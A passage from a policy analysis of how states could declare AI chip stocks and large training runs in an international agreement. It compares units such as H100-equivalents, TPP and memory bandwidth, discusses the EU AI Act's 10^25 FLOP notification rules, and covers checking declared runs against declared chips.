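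Under the draft, broken chips stay on the register until their destruction is certified. The owner must destroy them under supervision and by an approved method, and may not sell or salvage parts without permission. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them for use at an unmonitored site. If 2% of the invented country's chips were broken, that would be 40,000 H100-equivalents, as much as two of its 20,000-chip sites. An agreement without inspectors could at least keep broken chips on a separate line until the state reports how and when it destroyed them.

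### Clusters that train together over distance

Developers no longer need all their chips in one building. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart give the example of a training run that needs 100,000 H100s and could use 20 data centres with 5,000 each. They expect such runs to be feasible with a tolerable loss of efficiency, and note that a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford to pay 30% more than it would for a single site.

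If states declare site by site, a threshold of 10,000 leaves all 100,000 chips out of the total, while a threshold of 1,000 includes them all. A low threshold thus achieves much of what a rule on linked sites would, without anyone having to know which sites are used together for training. The alternative is to apply the threshold to all the chips one operator owns, though an operator can also divide its chips among several companies.

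Many developers will have ordinary reasons to link their sites. *Weekly*, a newsletter issue on remote access to compute, summarises a report on Europe, whose chips are spread across clusters that are each too small for frontier training. Europe could use its existing chips for such training only if it linked the clusters. A declaration should therefore record links as routine information about a site, not as evidence of wrongdoing.

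The bandwidth condition is the part of the draft's definition most likely to become outdated. New training methods exchange data between chips much less often, and Kryś and colleagues put the reduction in traffic at a thousandfold or more. A thousandfold reduction would bring a job that needed 25 Gbit/s down to 25 Mbit/s, a speed many homes have. The draft still covers a network with such slow links, because its chips work on a task together. But that depends on what the chips are doing, which an inspector cannot determine from a list of serial numbers. MIRI concedes that a rule against such networks is not necessarily enforceable.

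How far training across distant sites has advanced is disputed. The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Kryś and colleagues, who found that startups had already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters with chips on different continents. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text), training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The draft would require a run of that size to be reported but would not ban it. Kryś and colleagues think it is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the frontier. The survey warns that if they continue to scale, large training runs could cease to be physically detectable within a decade.

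The survey also presents the strongest sceptical view, Mueller's argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. This is a serious objection to a ban but a weaker one to a declaration, which can miss many small clusters and still give a fair picture of a country's capacity, as long as most of that capacity stays in large sites.

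Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and, if that fails, lowering their maximum size, which would require more intrusive tracking. Both measures would still need evidence that does not depend on the definition of what counts, such as evidence from the whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting that *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* recommends.

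### A fixed threshold or a revised one

Better algorithms let developers reach the same level of capability with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. To keep the same capabilities out of reach of unregistered clusters, the size limit would have to fall just as fast. If the factor is 3, the limit of 16 H100s drops to about five after one year and below a single H100 after about two and a half years. If it is 60, the limit drops below a single H100 in about eight months. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2.

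Better hardware, unlike better algorithms, is a reason to raise the limit. If performance per chip keeps rising by a factor of 1.6 a year, a single chip will match 16 H100s about six years after the H100 appeared. A limit fixed at 16 H100-equivalents would then cover anyone who owned two such chips, including the small users it was meant to exempt. A treaty body could raise the limit to exempt them again, but it could not then also lower the limit to keep up with better algorithms.

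Scher and colleagues try to avoid this problem by restricting research that makes training more efficient, so that the limit can hold for longer. They also let the head of the Technical Body change the cluster size immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto it. A limit that protects a ban probably needs an emergency power like this, even though the veto makes lasting changes difficult.

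For a plain declaration, frequent changes to the threshold do more harm than good because they make totals hard to compare over time. If the invented country's threshold falls from 1,000 to 100, its declared total rises from 1.7 million to 1.88 million, an increase of nearly 11%, even though it has added no chips. A rival that saw only the totals might mistake this for a build-up. A threshold fixed for several years, with a scheduled review, would work better. In the year of any change, each state would report its total under both the old and new thresholds.

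## Measuring the total: operations per second, chip counts and H100-equivalents

Once states have agreed which chips count, they need a unit for adding them up. Nvidia's GB300, from its newer Blackwell generation, does two and a half times as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as an H100, so a simple count of the two chips would be a poor measure of their total computing power. Negotiators could choose from six kinds of unit.

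| Unit | What it captures | What it misses | How others can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count by model | The physical objects a state holds | How powerful each model is | Count chips, compare serial numbers and sales records |
| Peak rate (FLOP/s) in a stated number format | Speed of arithmetic | Memory, networking, software | Check the chip count, then the maker's data sheet |
| TPP | Speed of arithmetic, adjusted for the length of the numbers | Whether developers can use the shortest formats | As for peak rate |
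| H100-equivalents | Peak rate, in a unit that is easy to picture | As for peak rate | Check the chip count, then the agreed conversion |
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | Ability to run large models for many users | Speed of arithmetic, which limits most training | Check the chip count, then the data sheet |
| Electrical power | Roughly how much hardware can run at once | Efficiency, which differs between chips | Estimate it from outside the site |

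Chip counts are the easiest of these to verify, but they miss growth that comes from better chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's AI chips (tensor processing units, or TPUs) in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled.

Outsiders can estimate a data centre's power draw without entering the building, but it converts only roughly to computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its power figures on each chip's rated maximum, and a data centre typically draws about twice as much power as its chips. Newer chips also tend to do more arithmetic per watt, so power works better as a check on a declared total than as the unit for declaring it.

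### The formulas

Peak rate, TPP and H100-equivalents all start from the maximum speed on the maker's data sheet. The United States uses TPP to decide which chips need an export licence:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

A chip that works with numbers half as long can usually do about twice as many operations per second, so the two changes cancel out. For the H100, the calculation gives almost the same result at 16 bits and at 8:

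989 × 16 = 15,824

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The small difference comes from rounding. Scher and colleagues' formula has an extra factor of two because it starts from multiply-accumulate steps, each of which counts as two operations. In each step, a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running sum.

They also specify "non-sparse" rates. Chipmakers often advertise a sparse rate as well, usually twice as high, which a chip reaches only when it can skip zeros arranged in a set pattern. The H100's sparse rate at 16 bits is 1,979 trillion operations per second, the same as its ordinary rate at 8 bits. An official who copied the sparse rate from the data sheet by mistake could double the declared total.

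The formula for H100-equivalents is:

H100-equivalents = sum over chip types of (number of chips × chip's rate ÷ H100's rate)

A chip's rate and the H100's rate must be measured in the same number format. Scher and colleagues use 16-bit operations, of which the H100 does 989 trillion per second. Epoch AI uses 8-bit operations, of which the H100 does 1,979 trillion per second. Epoch AI expresses totals in H100s because people find a familiar chip easier to grasp than a number with 20 zeros, and the H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Google's TPU v7 does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPU v7s are about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

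### Two fleets in several units

Suppose country A has 100,000 H100s, 50,000 TPU v7s and 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and country B has only 150,000 GB300s. The next table gives the makers' specifications, rounded, except for the 910C's rates, which are derived from an estimate by the US think tank IFP. Rates are in trillions of operations per second. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that Nvidia's H200 has about 32% more processing power than the 910C. The H200 has the same peak rate as the H100, so the 910C's rate would be about 750 at 16 bits and 1,500 at 8 bits.

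| Chip | 16-bit rate | 8-bit rate | 4-bit rate | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 15,824 | 80 | 3.4 |
| TPU v7 | 2,300 | 4,600 | none | 36,800 | 192 | 7.4 |
| Ascend 910C | 750 | 1,500 | none | 12,000 | 128 | 3.2 |
| GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 | 288 | 8.0 |

At 8 bits, country A's total is:

100,000 × (1,979 ÷ 1,979) + 50,000 × (4,600 ÷ 1,979) + 300,000 × (1,500 ÷ 1,979) ≈ 444,000 H100-equivalents

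The same method gives 379,000 for country B. Other units give quite different pictures of the same two fleets.

| Unit | Country A | Country B | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 450,000 | 150,000 | A |
| Peak rate at 16 bits | 4.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s | A |
| H100-equivalents at 16 bits | 444,000 | 379,000 | A |
| H100-equivalents at 8 bits, integers allowed | 444,000 | 379,000 | A |
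| H100-equivalents at 8 bits, floating-point only | 330,000 | 379,000 | B |
| H100-equivalents at 4 bits | 444,000 | 1,137,000 | B |
| TPP | 7.0 billion | 9.0 billion | B |
| Memory | 56 million GB | 43 million GB | A |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.7 million TB/s | 1.2 million TB/s | A |

The 4-bit row uses 8-bit rates for chips that have no 4-bit arithmetic. This seems fairest because a chip can store a model's parameters in 4 bits and still calculate in 8, as IFP points out for the H200.

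Scher and colleagues' definition of an H100-equivalent has the same problem. They define it as 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits "or" a TPP of 15,824. These are equivalent for the H100 but not for the GB300, because the US rules use whichever format gives a chip its highest TPP, and the GB300's 4-bit rate is three times its 8-bit rate rather than twice. One GB300 is therefore 2.5 H100-equivalents by the first definition and 3.8 by the second. Country B's total would be 379,000 or 569,000, and only the second puts it ahead of country A. The draft adds up TPP when it measures clusters, so the second definition seems to be the intended one, but an agreement that relied on national totals would need to specify this.

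### Why the number format matters

Scher and colleagues and Epoch AI differ on whether to use 16 or 8 bits, but the choice has no effect on either country's total when 8-bit integers are allowed. Epoch AI expects it to make no difference in most cases, because peak speed usually doubles when the length of the numbers halves. The choice can change the total when chips don't follow this pattern.

The total depends partly on whether the rule accepts integer arithmetic or only floating-point arithmetic. Floating-point numbers can represent a much wider range of values than integers with the same number of bits. The 910C does 8-bit arithmetic only on integers. Epoch AI accepts either kind, so the chip counts as 0.76 of an H100. If the rule accepted only floating-point arithmetic, officials would have to use the 910C's 16-bit rate, and the chip would count as 0.38. Country A's total would then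 fall by 114,000 H100-equivalents, and it would no longer have the lead.

Four-bit arithmetic makes a larger difference. Shorter numbers let a chip calculate faster but introduce more errors. As of December 2025, IFP knew of no flagship model trained entirely in 4-bit arithmetic. Companies were starting to run models in 4-bit formats, but they often mixed in longer formats and so didn't get the full 4-bit speed. Country B's 1.1 million H100-equivalents at 4 bits would therefore have overstated what the country could do at the time. But Nvidia researchers had trained a 12-billion-parameter model in a 4-bit format with little loss of quality, so the higher figure could become realistic later.

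The choice of measure changes IFP's comparison of the United States and China, the two countries most likely to negotiate. Assuming no American exports to China and no smuggling, IFP forecast that the ratio of American to Chinese gains in AI computing power from chips made in 2026 would be 21 to 1 at 8 bits and 49 to 1 at 4 bits. An earlier IFP report used TPP and got 31 to 1. IFP now thinks TPP can mislead when used to compare chips of different generations, because it treats operations on short and long numbers as interchangeable.

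### Peak rate and delivered performance

None of these figures measures how much useful work a chip does. A chip often waits for data from its memory or from other chips. Epoch AI lists software support, model design, the type of job and the network as further reasons why results differ from the data sheet. In the Colossus example, xAI was therefore assumed to get only 40% of the maximum out of its chips.

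Peak rates and measured results can also differ on which chip is better, and by how much. The GB300 has the same peak 8-bit rate as its predecessor, the GB200, and 1.5 times its peak 4-bit rate. Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能* reports that the GB300 produced 1.2 to 1.3 times as much text per chip as the GB200 on three large language models. Counting 8-bit operations therefore misses the improvement, and counting 4-bit operations overstates it.

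States could instead declare measured performance, but this can change even when the hardware does not. According to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, in a 2026 round of training benchmarks AMD improved its results by about 20% on the same hardware through better software, and Nvidia improved its own by 20% to 85%, depending on the model and the task. A software update could therefore look like a build-up of chips. Inspectors would also have to know what software each operator used, which operators would not want to show them.

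Peak rate has the advantage of depending only on the chip, but it overstates some countries' computing power more than others'. IFP says the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips is wider in practice than their specifications suggest, because Huawei's software is prone to faults that are hard to fix, especially in large clusters. Two-thirds of country A's chips are Huawei 910Cs, so its lead of 65,000 H100-equivalents could easily disappear in real training.

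How an operator arranges its chips also affects how much work they can do. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* objects that monitoring mostly ignores this. It gives the example of an Nvidia design in which one set of chips handles the part of inference that needs the most arithmetic and another handles the part that needs the most memory. The operator gets more out of the same hardware, but the declared peak rate stays the same. This is a good reason to treat a national total as a rough measure of potential, but a weaker reason to declare configurations, because an operator can change them between declarations.

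### Memory and running models

Peak rate is most misleading for inference, which has two stages. The chip first processes the user's whole request, in a stage called prefill that is limited mainly by arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, in a stage called decoding, and has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token.

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, fills 70 GB. An H100 can read 3,400 GB per second, so it can read the whole model about 49 times a second and generate at most 49 tokens a second for a single user. At two operations per parameter for each token, this uses about 7 trillion operations per second, less than 0.4% of the chip's maximum. The H200 has the same maximum but reads 4,800 GB per second, so it can generate up to 69 tokens a second.

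Operators make better use of a chip's arithmetic capacity by serving many users at once, since one pass through the parameters can produce a token for each of them. But every conversation needs its own working memory. After loading the model, the H100 has 10 GB left and the H200, with 141 GB in all, has 71 GB. If each conversation takes 1 GB, the H100 has room for 10 and the H200 for 71. The gain in speed is smaller than this difference, because the chip also has to read all that working memory. Each chip counts as one H100-equivalent, even though Nvidia reports that the H200 can run language models up to twice as fast as the H100, according to IFP.

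The H20 is a more extreme case, and it matters for any declaration by China. Nvidia designed it to stay under American export limits, with only 15% of the H100's 8-bit rate, but its memory bandwidth of 4 TB/s is higher than the H100's. IFP estimates that about 1.46 million H20s were in place by the end of 2025. Together they equal 218,000 H100s in 8-bit operations per second, but about 1.7 million in memory bandwidth. A rival that saw only the first figure would badly underestimate how many users or AI agents those chips could serve.

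Chipmakers are further weakening the link between a chip's memory and its arithmetic speed. According to PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs*, AMD's MI450X and MI455X have the same computing capability and bandwidth, but the first has 288 GB of memory and the second 432 GB. Any unit based on computing rate or bandwidth would count them as equal. Amazon has paired its Trainium3 chip with a second chip, built around very fast memory, that takes over the decoding. Amazon's own figures, reported in Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*, show one model's output rising from just over 400 tokens a second to as many as 2,200. It is not obvious how much the second chip should add to a national total.

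Epoch AI has responded with a separate index for inference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips on memory and communication between chips, as well as FLOP/s. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when AI agents work with long documents, with about 262,000 tokens of stored text and 1,000 new tokens per request, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's total chip capacity grew 2.6-fold in 8-bit arithmetic in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but 4.6-fold on this index. Blackwell chips provided half of the world's peak arithmetic capacity and about 73% of its capacity for this kind of inference.

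The index would be hard to use as a second official unit because the conversions between chips are far from settled. A GB300 is equivalent to 2.5 H200s on 8-bit arithmetic and to eight on Li's index, although a test with one model, Kimi K3, found only about half the throughput that the index predicted. Nvidia has advertised the closely related GB200 as 30 times better than the H200. IFP divides that figure by 2 for 4-bit arithmetic and by 3.5 for networking, which leaves about 4.3 per chip, or only 1.7 after adjusting for the GB200's higher price. States with different chips would have good reason to prefer different conversions.

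Scher and colleagues still consider operations per second the most relevant measure for training and think memory matters less overall. That is reasonable for an agreement that limits training runs, but one concerned with how many AI agents a country could deploy would need to give memory much more weight.

### How the ozone treaty handles conversion weights

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out substances that damage the ozone layer, had to add up chemicals that differ in how much harm they do per tonne. Its annexes give each substance a weight, called its ozone-depleting potential, relative to a reference chemical, CFC-11. CFC-113 has a weight of 0.8 and halon-1301, once common in fire extinguishers, has a weight of 10. If a country produces 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113, its weighted total is:

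1,000 × 1.0 + 500 × 0.8 = 1,400 ozone-weighted tonnes

This formula works the same way as the one for H100-equivalents, but its reference unit is CFC-11 instead of the H100. The treaty's drafters also dealt with several problems that negotiators of an agreement on AI chips would face.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol describes its weights for ozone-depleting substances as estimates that the parties will review and revise periodically. It gave no weight for one substance, halon-2402, which the parties later set at 6. If the parties cannot reach consensus on changing a weight, they can do so by a two-thirds majority, and the change binds all of them. They have not changed any of the other original weights. Later scientific assessments put halon-1211 at more than twice its treaty weight of 3, but the treaty still uses 3. Keeping the weights fixed, even when they are somewhat wrong, lets countries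 plan and keeps totals comparable from year to year.

The drafters also limited how far one substance could offset another. CFCs and halons have separate limits, so a country cannot offset extra halon production by cutting CFCs. In 2016 the parties added hydrofluorocarbons, which do little harm to ozone but warm the climate. They weighted these gases by their warming effect and kept that total separate too. An agreement on chips could similarly keep separate totals for arithmetic and memory.

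Perhaps the most useful precedent is that states report the unweighted tonnage of each substance, and the weights are applied only when the totals are calculated. If the parties change a weight, they can recalculate the total for every earlier year from the original reports.

Chips are harder to assign weights to than ozone-depleting chemicals. A chip's usefulness depends on its software and the job, whereas a molecule of CFC-11 does the same damage whoever releases it. New chips also appear every year, so the annex would need constant additions. Epoch AI's hardware database already covers more than 180 AI processors. Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China a veto, which either could use to block new weights that raised its total. The ozone treaty's majority rule makes it more difficult for one country to do this.

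### Which unit to declare

For most agreements, the best choice is to declare both the national number of chips of each model and a total in H100-equivalents, which anyone can calculate from those numbers using weights in an annex. Inspectors and customs officials can check the counts, while the total gives ministers a single figure to discuss. This could still be an aggregate declaration, because national counts do not identify sites.

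Declaring chip counts by model also makes the choice of number format less risky. If countries A and B declared only their 8-bit totals of 444,000 and 379,000, and developers later began to train in 4 bits, nobody could convert those figures to 4-bit totals. With counts by model, an analyst could calculate the new totals in a few minutes, for past years as well as the current one. If the annex listed each model's memory and bandwidth alongside its weight, anyone could calculate those totals too, and they would clearly reflect the 1.46 million H20s.

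The official total seems better measured in 8-bit operations. According to Epoch AI, 8-bit formats are now widely used for inference and, at major AI companies, for training. An 8-bit total would also be directly comparable with Epoch AI's public estimates of the world's stock. The annex should accept integer formats and state dense rates only. Practically every AI chip supports 16-bit operations, so using them instead would avoid the argument over whether to count integer formats. Most chips would have the same weight either way, so it matters more that all countries use the same format than which one they use.

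Much of the work on an annex has already been done. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* takes its specifications from makers' data sheets, although some entries are blank because the maker never published the figure. The annex's entries would have to be precise. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that GB200 and GB300 systems are rated about 10% higher per chip than the B200 and B300 sold separately, so an entry that just said "Blackwell" would let a state choose between the two ratings.

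The strongest argument against the pair is that counts by model reveal more than a government may be willing to show. They would reveal how many restricted chips China has, and Beijing could use them to learn how quickly the United States was replacing its older chips. A single total would hide both. If states refuse to give counts, the next best option is two totals, one in H100-equivalents and one for memory bandwidth. The second would at least help identify a fleet with low arithmetic performance but high memory bandwidth. But outsiders could hardly check either total, because many different mixtures of chips produce the same two numbers.

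Fixed weights would also influence which chips companies build. Nvidia designed the H20 around the limits in American export rules, and chipmakers could do the same with a treaty. If the official total counted only arithmetic speed, a country under a ceiling would buy chips with modest peak rates and a lot of memory. A declaration without a ceiling creates much less of this incentive, which is another reason to collect the figures before deciding on a limit.

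Chips without public specifications would remain a problem, because a state could design a processor for its own military and keep its speed secret or declare a figure far too low. The annex could count each unlisted chip as equal to the most powerful chip on the list until the state lets an independent laboratory test a sample. If the most powerful listed chip were the GB300, 10,000 unlisted chips would add about 25,000 H100-equivalents to the declared total. The state would have to submit a chip for testing to get a lower figure, and might choose not to if it wanted to look strong.

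## Declaring large training runs

The main figure to declare for each training run is its number of operations (FLOP). Developers have to estimate this number, usually in one of two ways.

### Estimating the size of a run

The first method starts from the model. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the rule of thumb mentioned earlier applies:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

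Each parameter takes part in about two operations while the model processes a token, and in about four more while the training program works out how to adjust the parameters. The second method, already used for Colossus, starts from the hardware and the share of its peak rate that it achieves (utilisation):

training FLOP = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

Suppose an invented developer trains a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens. It uses 5,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic for 52 days (4.49 million seconds) and puts utilisation at 40%. The two estimates are:

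6 × 200 billion × 7 trillion = 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP

5,000 × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 4.49 million seconds ≈ 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP

The results differ by 6%. Utilisation is the least certain input, and a true value of 38% would make them agree.

An honest official can make a large error with either method. Using the H100's 8-bit peak rate for this 16-bit run would double the hardware estimate to 1.8 × 10^25. The model formula gives too high a figure if the official enters all of a model's parameters when the design uses only some of them on each token. If the model uses a tenth of them, the estimate is ten times too high. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the European Commission, lists complex designs among the difficulties and calls for standard methods.

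For a declaration to other states, the hardware method has an advantage because inspectors can check the number of chips and the dates without learning anything about the model, whereas parameter and token counts are often trade secrets. If a developer is willing to show an inspector both estimates, the inspector can check each against the other, and a developer who wanted to understate a run would have to falsify two sets of records consistently.

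### The European Union's notification duty

The European Union already requires companies to report models based on training FLOP, although they report to the European Commission and not to other governments. Article 51 of the *AI Act*, the EU's main law on AI, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will.

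Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), companies should estimate a model's total training compute before pre-training, the large first run that gives the model its general abilities. If the estimate is above the threshold, they notify the Commission at once. If it is below, they keep tracking the total throughout the model's development. The notification gives the total to two significant figures and describes how the company estimated it. Companies may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30% of the reported figure.

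That margin is wide for a rule with a fixed threshold. A company whose model actually took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train could estimate 9.3 × 10^24 in good faith and not notify anyone. States that cared about a particular limit would need a tighter margin or a reporting threshold well below the limit.

A company can also argue in its notification that its model is less capable than the FLOP figure suggests, and the Commission decides whether to accept this. The duty to notify applies to foreign companies that put models on the EU market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It probably wouldn't cover a model that a ministry trained for its own use, but an agreement between rival states would almost certainly have to.

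The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The counting guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The Act obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal note that listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following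 months.

### What belongs to a run

Pre-training is only one part of developing a model. The next table adds invented figures for the rest of the 200-billion-parameter project and shows how the Commission's guidelines apply to each part.

| Activity | FLOP | Counted in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiments to choose a design | 1.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Large run that failed, results discarded | 2.0 × 10^24 | Probably not |
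| Pre-training | 8.4 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | 0.8 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training a reward model | 0.1 × 10^24 | No |
| Safety tests | 0.1 × 10^24 | No |
| All activities | 13.9 × 10^24 | 10.7 × 10^24 counted |

Pre-training alone used 0.84 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25. The Commission's count is 1.07 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, and the whole project used 30% more than that, or 1.39 × 10^25. Three states with identical projects could therefore truthfully report three different figures.

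Synthetic data is training material generated by another model. The European Commission counts the operations used to generate it, including those for text the developer later discards, but exempts publicly accessible data. On a literal reading, the hypothetical developer could publish its synthetic data and bring its count down to 9.9 × 10^24, just under the threshold. A treaty could close this gap by counting these operations for all data that the developer or its contractors generated, published or not.

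In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training program scores the attempts and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Most attempts affect the model only through their scores. The Commission's general rule counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, which seems to cover both the attempts and the adjustments. It excludes the training of reward models, which are separate models that some developers use for scoring.

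The draft by Scher and colleagues also covers reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, but apparently not the generation of synthetic data, which changes no parameters. The draft sets its limits per run and has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, so a developer could fine-tune an old model in 50 runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP, each too small to report. The total would be 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than four times the draft's limit for post-training. The Commission avoids this by treating everything a company does to a model after pre-training begins as work on the same model, and an agreement between states should do the same.

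The right approach is less obvious when one developer modifies another's model. In the EU, the second developer takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the second developer could use up to 10^25 FLOP without taking on those duties, a hundred times the post-training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The EU rule protects small firms from paperwork, but it would be a poor fit for an agreement meant to reveal large uses of compute.

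The number format causes less trouble for training runs than for chips. Scher and colleagues count the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The European Commission counts every operation equally. The two rules give the same count for formats of 16 bits or fewer. If one 32-bit operation is worth two 16-bit ones, a run of 6 × 10^24 operations in 32 bits would count as 1.2 × 10^25 under Scher and colleagues' draft and as 6 × 10^24 in the EU. Neither rule counts an operation in a shorter format as less than one operation, so a developer can't reduce a run's declared size by switching from 16 bits to 8.

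Whether a declaration should count failed runs depends on its purpose. If states want to know how capable a model might be, a run whose results the developer discarded is of little use to them, and the Commission's approach makes sense. If they want to know what a country's chips were doing, leaving out the failed run would omit about 12 days of use of 5,000 H100s. A declaration could easily list it on a separate line. When a developer resumes from a saved copy of the model instead of starting again, the earlier training contributed to the result and belongs in the main figure.

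When several sites work on one model, the reporting threshold has to apply to the whole run. Suppose data centres in three countries each do 4 × 10^24 FLOP of a joint run. The run totals 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds a threshold of 10^25, but each country's share falls below it. Each country could declare its own share and the run's total under a common reference number, so that readers neither miss the run nor count it three times. The threshold also has to apply to the combined compute when developers train separate models and then merge their parameters, which is how the Commission counts it.

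### Before or after, run by run or in total

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) says that developers can estimate training compute before a run and that others can verify it afterwards. The first property suits advance notice, and the second suits declarations of completed runs. A ban or an approval system such as the one proposed by Scher and colleagues needs advance notice, because it gives other states time to object or ask questions. But competitors also learn from it when a company is starting its next model, possibly months before release. A developer may also change its plans after giving notice of 10^25 FLOP, stopping at half of that because the results are disappointing or continuing to twice as much because they are good.

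A report after the run can give the actual amount of computing used, the number format and the chip-hours at each site, but it comes too late to stop the run. It may be enough for states that only want reassurance, and it is easier to accept because the model is often public by then. States with a limit to enforce would want both a short notice before the run that gives a maximum size and a later report that explains any difference. Since developers keep training models after release, the later report would also need updates, possibly whenever the total computing used to train the model increases by an agreed percentage.

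States also have to choose between declaring a list of runs and declaring one sum for the year. A sum of 2 × 10^26 FLOP could be a single run of that size or twenty runs of 10^25, so it can't be used to check a limit on individual runs. But it hides the size of a country's largest model, which governments and companies may insist on. As a compromise, states could declare the sum and the number of runs in each size band, for example 18 between 10^24 and 10^25, six between 10^25 and 10^26, and one above that. They should divide runs that continue into a new year according to when the chips did the work, because otherwise the sum can't be compared with the stock of chips.

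### From declared chips to possible runs

That comparison is the best quick check on a declaration of runs. If a country declares 100,000 H100-equivalents and they all train in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, the most they can do in 90 days (7.78 million seconds) is:

100,000 × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

If the country's declared runs for those 90 days add up to 5 × 10^26 operations, the figures need an explanation. The country may have more chips than it declared, or its companies may have rented chips abroad. There may also be an innocent technical reason, such as the use of 8-bit arithmetic, in which the same chips can do about 6.2 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation. A skilled developer may also get more than 40%. States should therefore declare the number format of each run, and whoever checks the figures should assume a fairly high utilisation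 to avoid accusing honest states.

The check can catch declared runs that exceed the chips' capacity, but it can't rule out undeclared ones. If the declared runs add up to 2 × 10^26 operations, the chips could have done another 1.1 × 10^26. They may have been serving users, running experiments or standing idle, or they may have trained an undeclared model using ten times the computation of the EU threshold. The next table shows how small a share of the 90-day supply of 216 million chip-hours a hidden run would need under the same assumptions.

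| Size of hidden run | Chip-hours needed | Share of 90-day supply |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.7 million | 0.3% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | 3.3% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | 33% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 702 million | 325% |

The declared stock alone rules out a run of 10^27 FLOP within 90 days, since it would take the whole fleet more than nine months. To rule out smaller runs, other states need evidence of what the chips were doing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' work and verifiers check it, for instance by re-running some of the jobs. The operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. Scher and Thiergart warn that this last step is not trivial with most ways of checking. In the example, the operator would have to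 account for 99.7% of the chip-hours to rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, and about two-thirds to rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP.

Compute accounting covers only known chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the task of confirming that developers used declared compute as they claimed from the task of ruling out undeclared use. The second task has two parts, because undeclared use can happen in a known data centre or a hidden one.

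### Does training FLOP still track capability?

Some researchers object that the size of a training run is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the most widely discussed threat to this kind of governance is that the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. It cites Sara Hooker, who argued in 2024 that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". If the compute needed falls by a factor of three a year, the lowest rate Barnett cites, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 in 2026.

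Individual models support the objection. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, its successor DeepSeek-R1 at 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at 5 × 10^24. All three were at or near the state of the art in 2025 but at or below half the EU threshold, so the threshold misses some strong models. Bertuzzi's report of tens of models about to cross it suggests that it also no longer singles out the few most advanced ones.

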